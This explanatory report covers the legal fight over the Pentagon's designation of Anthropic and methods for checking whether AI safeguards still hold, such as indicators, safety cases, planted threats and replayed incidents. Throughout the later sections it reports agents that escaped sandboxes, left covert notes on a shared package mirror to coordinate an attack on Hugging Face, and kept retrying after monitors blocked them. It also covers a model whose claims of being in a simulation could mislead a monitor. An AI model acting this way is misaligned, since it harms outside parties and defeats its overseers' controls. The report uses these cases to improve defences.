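Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the two designations went to different courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the older law. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that it applies to covert attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had failed to consider milder measures, such as not buying Claude. As evidence that the stated fear wasn't genuine, she noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

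On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the court applied a broader 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. The majority was not swayed by the lack of a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

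Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word covers only deceptive, subversive acts. In her view, the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals court in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had retaliated for speech, while the appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

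On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The designation under the 2018 law stands unless the court decides otherwise. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too.

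### Whose risk does a shut-off switch reduce?

A developer that runs a model on its own service can update or stop it, which is a valuable safeguard because the developer can cut off a criminal or repair a fault within hours. A customer who doubts the developer sees the same power as a threat. Both views can be right, because the people a shutdown protects are often not the people a mistaken shutdown would harm.

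Suppose a developer can shut down a model that a hospital uses. Each year, the model has a 2% chance of going wrong in a way that only a shutdown would stop. That would do $10 million of harm, $1 million of it to the hospital and the rest to other people. The developer also has a 1% chance of shutting the model down by mistake, which would cost the hospital $5 million.

| | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm added | Net effect |
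|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $200,000 | $50,000 | +$150,000 |
| The hospital alone | $20,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |

The switch does more good than harm overall, but the hospital has a sound reason to refuse it. This is a trade-off between different parties' risks. It becomes an inversion, where the switch does more harm than good overall, if the chance of a wrongful shutdown rises above 4%, for instance because the developer is hostile or criminals have taken over the developer's systems.

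Like the hospital, the Pentagon would be harmed by a wrongful shutdown, while much of the harm from having no outside check would fall on the people whom a faulty weapon might kill or an unlawful programme might spy on. The check was weak anyway. Anthropic couldn't see or stop a breach of its two bans, so they could restrain only officials who chose to honour the contract, and they gave the company no technical means of interrupting an operation.

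The designation is also a safeguard, meant to protect against a supplier that might interfere, and it is a better candidate than the bans for a safeguard that has turned harmful. It removes one supplier of opaque models but leaves the Pentagon relying on others. The Pentagon also loses a product that Hegseth himself credited with "exquisite capabilities". Henderson pointed out that Anthropic's replacement will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That gives the replacement a reason to keep quiet about what its model can't safely do, which the military needs to know before it relies on the model.

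The dispute also affects other companies. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors. Lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

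The majority answers that the secretary was entitled to "a clean break" instead of a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every contractor. That is reasonable if the danger is urgent. But the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and it could have kept the tested version running while it looked for another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with. The designation was probably worse than that alternative. Whether it was worse than doing nothing depends on how likely Anthropic was to interfere, and the public evidence gives little reason to think interference was likely.

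### What offline use costs and gains

Customers who run a model offline get fixes late. When Anthropic trained a stricter filter for Fable 5, it could apply the filter to everyone on its own service at once. The operators of a classified network have to wait for a new version and then test it. If a developer releases an improved model every 30 days and each one spends 60 days in testing, the network always runs a model that is between 60 and 90 days old. The delay matters less than it would on the internet, because few attackers can reach the network directly, but it still leaves the model exposed to insiders and to outside documents that contain hidden instructions.

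Developers also learn less about honest mistakes. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the agency to fix it. On an offline network, Anthropic would learn of such a problem only if the customer reported it.

Deliberate misuse is the greater concern, because nobody misusing a model will report it to the developer. If an agency used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, the prompts and risk scores would stay with the agency. Inspectors, courts or legislators could still uncover the misuse, but they would need access to the records and a reason to look. An agency could reduce this risk by giving the risk scores to an independent inspector, without sending anything to the developer.

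In return, neither the developer nor a thief who breaks into its systems can read the customer's prompts. That benefit is very large for a military planner, for whom sending prompts to a private company for review would create a serious danger. An offline model also keeps working through outages, account bans and political disputes. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on its own service during the export controls of June 2026, but it could not have suspended a copy on somebody else's isolated network. The model also stays the same until the customer installs a new version, so the customer's test results remain valid until then.

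A defence ministry with its own testers and security staff probably gains more than it loses by running a model offline, though doing so moves some risk onto the people its officials might misuse the model against. A small firm with nobody to test new versions or read the logs would keep its prompts private but miss fixes and overlook misuse by its own staff. If its prompts weren't very sensitive, going offline could easily do it more harm than good.

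## How can a lab notice that a safeguard's assumptions have failed?

Military planners and safety engineers have long had to work out when the reasoning behind a plan no longer holds. They start by writing down the assumptions that the plan or safeguard depends on. Then they decide which of these could stop being true and choose an *indicator* in advance, which is a measurement that would show an assumption is failing.

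### Finding the assumptions

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as the Cold War ended and forecasts based on past trends became unreliable. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the method into five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan, and keep those that would force significant changes to the plan if they were false.
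2. Decide which of them could plausibly fail within the period that the plan covers.
3. For each of these, choose a *signpost*, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which help the assumption to hold.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last two steps with the example of a dinner date. Getting an unreliable car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. For a lab that isolates its agents, giving each agent its own package server would be a shaping action. A tool that can stop every run at once, like the one OpenAI is building, would be a hedging action.

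The first step, identifying the assumptions, is the hardest because planners rarely state them. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking, for each choice in a plan, what about the world would make it the right choice. For example, an army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about its enemies or its weapons. A plan to train excellent soldiers reveals much less, since any army would plan to do that.

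When Dewar and colleagues applied this method to a draft Army doctrine from 1990, they found 23 assumptions, only 15 of which the Army's documents had stated. One of the unstated assumptions was that American long-range weapons would be effective in battle. They printed nine of the 23 as examples and concluded that only the unstated ones among those nine were arguably important enough to change the plan.

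The same question applies to a sandbox. OpenAI gave its agents a package mirror instead of access to public registries. That choice makes sense only if agents can do nothing but fetch packages through the mirror, an assumption that was false from the start.

People also lose track of assumptions they once knew they were making. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar explains that a successful plan becomes routine and people stop questioning what everyone around them accepts. The book recommends showing an outsider the list of assumptions and telling them it includes every important one the planners could think of. The outsider often then adds one that seems obvious.

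### From an assumption to a warning sign

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, adapted RAND's method to accident prevention. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she defines a *leading indicator* as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that someone must act to prevent an accident. Collecting more data isn't enough. NASA's space shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month shortly before it lost Columbia, and none helped predict the loss.

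Leveson's process starts with the losses engineers want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The engineers then consider four ways each control could go wrong. For example, a pause on a lab's test runs could fail because nobody orders it, it interrupts a job at a dangerous moment, it comes too late, or it ends before anyone has fixed the problem. Working out how each failure could happen reveals what the engineers have been assuming.

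Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Its designers required it to cope with 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, because they assumed traffic would get no denser than that for 20 years. Many of its calculations depend on this figure, so somebody has to monitor traffic density and have the calculations redone if it rises.

The designers also assumed that every aircraft carries a working transponder, a radio that reports its position. TCAS doesn't display an aircraft without one, so a pilot can't use TCAS to discover that this assumption has failed. A lab has the same problem if it looks for escaped agents only in the logs of the network they were supposed to stay on.

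For every indicator, Leveson wants people to specify the assumption behind it, how and when they will check it, and what they will do if the assumption is false. They should agree on the action beforehand, because people tend to find reasons to dismiss bad news once it arrives. She also suggests that the indicator's owner may need to be independent of managers under pressure to deliver.

Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, the plant had both an indicator and a list of broken assumptions, but nobody with the duty and independence to act on them. The indicator was an alarm for rising temperatures in a dangerous chemical, which a refrigeration unit kept cold. After the plant switched off the unit, probably to save money, it raised the alarm's threshold to match, which removed the early warning. Two years before the leak, auditors had reported most of the practices that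 led to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

Leveson also advises keeping an assumption on the list even if its failure seems unlikely. Boeing expected a type of battery failure on its 787 airliner to happen once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the expected rate. She recommends asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, then ranking the indicators by how bad the consequences of a failure would be.

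That could produce an unmanageably long list for AI, since a future model might plausibly do many things. The lists were manageable in the cases Leveson reports. A review of a new safety organisation at NASA identified 250 risks, most of which did not need continual monitoring. At a drinking water plant, a related method produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff, and managers adopted 14. These examples suggest that the method is practical, but they don't measure how many accidents it prevents.

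### Safety cases that change

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers use one throughout a system's life, partly because it makes clear how overall safety changes if a safeguard stops working. A team that learns its sandbox leaks could look up every conclusion that relied on the sandbox. The drawback is that the argument takes work to write and maintain.

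Safety engineers call a possible flaw in such an argument a *defeater*. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each one, with its potential impact, the reasons for taking it seriously or dismissing it, and the assumption behind that judgement. A reviewer can then reopen the question if the context changes. For example, the UK AI Security Institute accepted the risk of open internet access in its hacking tests. A card that gave the weakness of models at the time as the reason would have made it easier to see that the decision needed review when stronger models arrived.

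UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires manufacturers to keep checking their safety cases against what happens on the road. They do this with *safety performance indicators*, each of which compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Some are lagging indicators, which count past incidents. Others are leading indicators, such as how often a fail-safe activates unexpectedly. Lagging indicators alone don't satisfy the standard.

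Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, write that when an indicator crosses its threshold, a manufacturer can slow the vehicles down, keep them out of certain areas or ground the whole fleet while it corrects the software and the safety case. They also point out that a crossed threshold means the indicator's claim has failed, but a claim can also fail while its indicator looks normal.

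They propose monitoring the indicators too, for instance by counting losses that no lower-level indicator predicted. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would count as one, since Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. By this measure, one such incident is a reason to review all the indicators, not only the safeguard that failed.

An indicator also needs a stated amount of use, called its exposure, because a count of events can't be interpreted without it. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give the example of an aircraft that steers itself along the runway and is allowed to run off the side at most once in a million taxi operations. The exposure is the million taxi operations.

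Labs now run so many agents that some may escape a sandbox even if each one is unlikely to. If each agent has a probability *p* of escaping, the chance that none of *n* agents escapes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 1,000 runs without an escape, a lab can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 0.3%. But if *p* were 0.3%, a test with 20,000 agents would produce about 60 escapes. To be equally confident that *p* is below one in 20,000, the lab would need around 60,000 runs without an escape. This calculation assumes that agents don't help one another, so it wouldn't have applied at OpenAI.

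A clean record can also make people careless. Denney and Pai describe *practical drift*, in which staff relax one control after another to improve performance, see no accidents and conclude that the system is still safe, although the risk has risen. In their example, operators might let an aircraft stray further from the centre line in good weather to get more traffic through. A *dynamic* safety case is meant to detect such drift. It links operational measurements to the safety argument and the risk estimate, so that engineers revise both as the evidence changes.

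Frontier AI labs have adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind has published a safety case about scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. But according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), frontier developers don't give customers safety cases for the models they buy. A company that puts a model into a robot therefore can't see which of the developer's assumptions its product breaks. The measures that OpenAI and Anthropic announced after their incidents in 2026 are mainly stronger isolation, more monitoring and further training of their models. Two of the measures, OpenAI's continuous tests of its safeguards and Anthropic's search of past runs, check assumptions directly.

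### A register entry for a package mirror

A lab can combine these methods in a register that lists each safeguard with the assumptions behind it. An entry for the package mirror that OpenAI used in the spring of 2026 could look like this (a "workload" is one job, with its agent and sandbox):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | A package mirror that supplies software to sandboxed agents, so that they don't contact public registries |
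| Assumption | Agents can use the mirror only to fetch packages, and no workload can read what another wrote |
| What would falsify it | One workload reads a file, folder name or other trace that another workload left |
| Indicator | Number of planted markers recovered. A test workload leaves random strings wherever it can write, and a second one with an ordinary agent's access searches for them |
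| Threshold | One marker |
| When to check | Before each large run and after every change to the mirror, with no agents connected, and daily on an identical copy during long runs |
| Owner | A security engineer outside the team that runs the tests, with authority to stop them |
| Action | Stop all runs that use the mirror, remove agents' ability to write to it, search it for messages, and resume only after the check passes |

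The assumption that the mirror contacts only package registries would need its own entry. A test workload could try to use the mirror to fetch a page from a server the lab controls, again with a threshold of one.

Many teams would instead monitor whether the mirror is running, which is little evidence that the safeguard still protects anyone. A dashboard that tracked only server uptime would presumably have shown no problem for most of the 53 days between the agents' first note and the crash of OpenAI's mirror.

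The planted markers are an indicator of validity because they test the assumption itself. This check would have failed the first time anyone ran it, before any agent had misbehaved, because the shared credential let every workload write to the mirror. Even a count of the files agents had created would have given a useful warning. OpenAI dates the first such file to 20 April, 22 days before the first note and 82 days before agents extracted data from a Hugging Face server.

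A check can miss a failure if it tests too narrowly or runs too rarely. After OpenAI rebuilt the mirror in July and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make, a test that only tried to upload a file might have passed, even though agents could still write messages in folder names. Agents had a new message board within three days of the rebuild, so a weekly check could easily have come too late.

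The check could also do harm. OpenAI found that during training, agents that came across notes on shared systems sometimes inferred that other agents were present and that they could use those systems to collaborate. A marker left on a live mirror might give agents the same idea, so the entry specifies a mirror with no agents connected or a separate copy.

### Continuous tests and searches of old runs

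OpenAI now plans to continuously test its security *invariants*, which are properties that should hold at all times, such as "no test workload can reach the internet". It argues that establishing them once is not enough, because a mistake or several unrelated changes over a few weeks can open a gap. It will use its own models to keep testing whether the invariants can be broken. It is also adding automated probes that check whether controls work, and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alert when something accesses them. In August, its existing security teams were still doing the first assessments, and the more autonomous testing was under development.

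An agent is better suited to this testing than a fixed script because it can look for routes that nobody thought of, such as messages in folder names. However, a test that finds nothing shows only that this model found nothing in the time it had, and a model from the same family as the agents it is testing may overlook routes that a later model finds. The testing agents also need containment, since their job is to look for ways out.

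A lab can also find a failed assumption by searching old runs, as Anthropic did. Its July review of 141,006 runs missed the fourth incident because it covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The same kind of false belief had caused the incidents. Anthropic noticed the missing runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. This search was much better designed because it looked for evidence in the transcripts instead of relying on what people believed about the network.

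Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search was complete. A search that catches 47% of such incidents would find four out of four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unknown case. The reviewer may also have consistently missed some kinds of incident, since Mythos 5's claims of being in a simulation would have led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

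A search of old runs finds problems late. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. But if the lab has kept the transcripts, such a search can reveal a problem that nobody thought to write an indicator for.

### When the model outgrows the software around it

Some assumptions concern the model's abilities, and these can fail without any change to the network or the safeguards. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the software that runs Claude as an agent encodes assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own, which "can go stale as models improve". For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so Anthropic's engineers added resets. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer useful.

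The resets were meant to improve performance, not safety, but a safeguard can become useless in the same way. Monitoring won't reveal this if the safeguard still runs as designed, so the lab has to test the new model with and without it.

A stale assumption about security is more dangerous. Developers often limit the damage from a stolen access token by giving it narrow permissions. Anthropic points out that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting smarter. In its newer design, the sandbox that runs Claude's code never contains the tokens. For many tools, a separate program fetches the token and makes the request for Claude.

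Keeping the tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them is what RAND calls a shaping action. The safeguard then relies on a property of the software that an engineer can test directly, rather than on a guess about how clever the model is. Claude can still misuse whatever access the separate program gives it, so the permissions need limits too.

When a lab can't remove an assumption from a safeguard's design, the arrival of a more capable model is an obvious signal to recheck it, and the lab knows about the model in advance. The public release date would be the wrong signal, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI would have had to review its mirror when it started training that model in June, or whenever a test showed a large gain in ability.

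Even a review of every new model misses changes that happen after deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticises the reports in which AI companies assess their models' dangers, because companies usually treat tests of a model's motives before deployment as valid for the whole deployment. Redwood argues that a few copies of a well-behaved model could adopt harmful goals while working on unusual tasks, and that these goals could then spread to other copies through shared code, stored memories or the internet. Tests before deployment might never reveal this, because the tasks that trigger it may occur only in real use.

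According to Redwood, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discusses this risk for a particular deployment. Redwood found no such discussion in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1, xAI's on Grok 4.1, OpenAI's on GPT-5.5 or Meta's on Muse Spark, though it thought Meta's assessed loss of control better than the others overall. The later sections of the Mythos report, which assess the overall risk, don't refer to the discussion.

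Redwood considers this kind of spread quite unlikely with current models, because they are unreliable and bad at secret long-term planning. It largely accepts Anthropic's argument that Mythos isn't skilled enough to spread harmful goals without someone noticing, but expects that argument to stop working soon. Its main example of traits spreading is a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which was very public and involved no secret plan. The message board at OpenAI is a closer example in one respect, because agents there drew others into an attack outside their assignments. Agents spread techniques and a shared project through the board, but there is no sign that it gave them lasting new goals.

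Redwood wants Anthropic to add the spread of harmful goals as a separate risk in its reports and to discuss whether a model's motives stay stable during deployment. That discussion would put in writing the currently unstated assumption that they do. A lab could then choose an indicator for this assumption, such as the results of repeating its pre-deployment tests on agents that have been working for weeks with their accumulated notes and memories.

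### Unlisted assumptions and misunderstood alerts

Planners can't list assumptions they don't know they hold. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can't know when their list is complete, and recommend repeating the exercise to improve it over time. An incomplete list can also misdirect monitoring. OpenAI's network controls were meant to address uncontrolled outgoing traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model did on the network. A lab that based its list on these sensible concerns could have tracked outgoing traffic carefully and still missed agents writing to each other on an internal server.

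Incidents reveal some of the missing assumptions. Leveson recommends asking, after every serious incident, why no indicator predicted it, then adding the missing indicator and correcting the process that left it out. Anthropic admits that before 2026 it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has now added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

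A longer list of indicators produces more false alarms. If a lab checks 250 indicators every day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 900 false alarms a year. People who see mostly false alarms get worse at recognising real ones, as has happened with approval prompts. Checks with a clear yes-or-no result, such as whether a planted marker turned up, should cause far fewer false alarms than a monitor that looks for "unusual" behaviour.

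Even a correct alert is useless if the person who receives it doesn't understand it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the mirror as a message board and a way into the network, but they let the test continue.

Barrett and colleagues worry that documents such as safety cases no longer prove that anyone understands the system, because people work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent document that no person has thought through. They propose requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

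A lab could apply the same idea to its on-call staff by showing them an alert about agents exchanging messages and asking what those agents might do next. Barrett and colleagues wrote tests like this for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it is unknown whether they distinguish good decision-makers from bad ones.

OpenAI is trying to rely less on the judgement of whoever is on call. It is writing a list of behaviours that responders must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and defining a response for each level of severity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. With these measures in place, a responder on 27 June would not have needed to work out why the message board mattered. But the people writing the list still have to anticipate dangerous behaviours,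 and in June OpenAI's staff didn't recognise this one even when they saw it.

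## How can a lab measure whether a safeguard does more harm than good?

An indicator can show a lab that a safeguard's assumption has failed, but not whether the safeguard now does more harm than good. To find that out, the lab has to estimate how outcomes with the safeguard differ from what would happen without it. Most labs have only a count of incidents, which is a poor substitute for that estimate.

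### Why incident counts mislead

Serious incidents are so rare that their yearly number varies a lot by chance. A lab that averages four a year will have two or fewer in about 24% of years even if nothing changes. A manager who introduced a new control just before such a year would probably credit the control for the low count.

Labs also put their strongest safeguards where they expect the most trouble, and better detection raises the number of incidents they record. Anthropic, for example, counted its fourth incident only because it had scanned more transcripts. Suppose a lab monitors its 1,000 riskiest jobs and leaves 9,000 ordinary ones unmonitored. Ten serious incidents occur in each group, but the lab learns of eight in the monitored group and two in the other. The recorded incident rate is then 36 times as high among monitored jobs, when the true rate is nine times as high. The lab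 also can't tell from these records how many incidents the monitor prevented.

A lab can get better evidence by planting known threats, comparing two randomly assigned versions of a safeguard, replaying past incidents, or withdrawing the safeguard in stages.

### Planting known threats

In a *seeded test*, an organisation plants harmless faults among real cases and records how many its reviewers catch. Airports have done this for years with *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a projection. Airports typically add these images to 1% to 4% of bags. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low.

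Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They first measured the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in skill instead of luck. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. Decisions about an individual's job call for at least 0.8. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has this reliability:

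*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. To reach 0.9, the airport would have needed about 3.9 times as many, or roughly 360 per screener.

By the last half-year, screeners were catching so many projections that their scores bunched near the top, and it took 189 projections to reach 0.7. The screeners may have become more skilled or grown familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%. A lab that reuses the same planted commands would have a similar problem, which would be worse if those commands got into a monitor's training data.

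The researchers also compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projections had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than on projections. Projections are therefore good for comparing screeners or tracking changes, but they overstate how many real threats get caught.

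Some projections are easier to find because they look fake, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found this kind of flaw in about one image in six. They estimated that without it, the miss rate at the airport they studied would be 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so the flaw has a small effect.

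Seeded tests also change the behaviour they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter T among many Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra cases with known targets. When there were two possible targets, students improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra cases. By analogy, a reviewer who keeps seeing planted database deletions may get better at catching deletions but no better at catching a leaked password. The catch rate may also fall when the planting stops. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better at improving detection than having two people read each scan.

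Planted threats can make reviewers less careful. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no projection. They recommend keeping covert tests for this reason, and because projections test only how well screeners read X-ray images.

Labs can test software in the same way. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who recreated failures to confirm that the matching checks would catch them. The project needed these tests because several of its backup monitors had checked only that intermediate steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed.

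The choice of planted actions affects the result. In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode, the automatic checker in Claude Code, missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of real actions that went beyond what a user wanted. The gap shows that a lab could get a flattering figure by testing only one kind of action. It doesn't prove that artificial cases are easier to catch, because the two sets also contained different kinds of action. Any planted action has to be harmless if nobody catches it, which a lab can ensure, for instance, by replacing the real command with one that does nothing.

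### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a safeguard that used to catch a share *p₁* of planted cases now catches only *p₂*. The approximate number of cases it needs in each group is:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The lab accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

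| Catch rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | About 80 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,090 |

A lab can therefore detect a badly weakened safeguard with about 160 planted cases in total, but detecting a small decline takes thousands. The formula assumes the cases are independent, and 80 slight variations on one command provide much less information than 80 different commands.

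A test with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. After *n* trials without a failure, a lab can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack Claude in auto mode and never succeeded, so at that confidence level the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

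Auto mode's 17% miss rate implies nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks comes from 10,000 actions, so the true rate could be about 0.3% to 0.5%.

These ranges account only for chance variation. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the checker may have done better or worse on those.

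### Comparing two versions at random

A lab can compare two versions of a safeguard by assigning them to jobs or teams at random. It then plants the same threats in both groups and records what each version catches, what harmless work it blocks and how often people try to get round it. Random assignment matters because people who choose different safeguards also differ in other ways. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode had this weakness because users picked the mode themselves.

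In a variant that a lab could copy, Becker and colleagues had each student do one block of searches with the extra cases and one without, in random order, so differences in skill between students couldn't explain the result. This works less well if the effect of one version carries over to the other. For example, a programmer who spends the morning clicking through approval prompts may be careless all afternoon. Randomising whole teams is better in that case, but the number of teams then limits the precision of the result, however many jobs each team runs.

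Software checkers don't need random assignment, because two versions can judge the same recorded actions. Anthropic did this with the two stages of auto mode:

| Version | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones. The first stage alone would stop about one more dangerous action than both stages together, but it would also block 810 more harmless ones. Using the first stage alone is better only if a dangerous action does at least roughly 800 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That may be the case at a bank but not for someone building a personal website.

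Randomized comparisons can't directly measure a safeguard's effect on very rare events. If a serious incident happens once in 10,000 jobs and a new safeguard halves that rate, a lab would need about 470,000 jobs in each group to detect the improvement. The lab has to rely on planted threats or minor incidents instead, and assume that a safeguard that handles those better also handles serious incidents better. A comparison also misses any effect that both groups share, such as a company cutting its security staff because it trusts the new system.

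### Replaying past incidents

A lab can also run the record of a real incident through a safeguard that was off, or didn't exist, at the time. This tests the safeguard against real threats, takes few resources and endangers nobody.

Anthropic tested several monitors on three of the incidents in which its models attacked outside systems. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. One kind of monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, would have missed the worst incident. Anthropic might not have found that weakness with artificial examples.

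A flag in a replay doesn't show how the incident would have ended, because a blocked agent can try something else. In a small number of runs, Anthropic therefore let the models continue after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

Past incidents are also a biased sample. All of them got past the safeguards in place at the time, so a replay leaves out the attacks those safeguards stopped and understates their benefit. Engineers who have read the transcripts can tune a new monitor to catch exactly those incidents. A monitor that flagged every action would catch them all, so the lab needs to replay ordinary work too, to measure false alarms.

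After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. That tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get, compared with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses to test research models. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on records of the attack. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

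The hundredfold drop suggests that the setup around a model can matter enormously, but the result is preliminary. OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to Codex's in another, and its word "can" may mean that the figure is a best case. The instructions and the software changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop. It also counts only the harm prevented, not any legitimate work that the customer setup might obstruct.

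Confirming a drop this large takes many runs. If models had misbehaved in 20% of runs before, a hundredfold drop would bring the rate to 0.2%. OpenAI would need about 1,500 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that.

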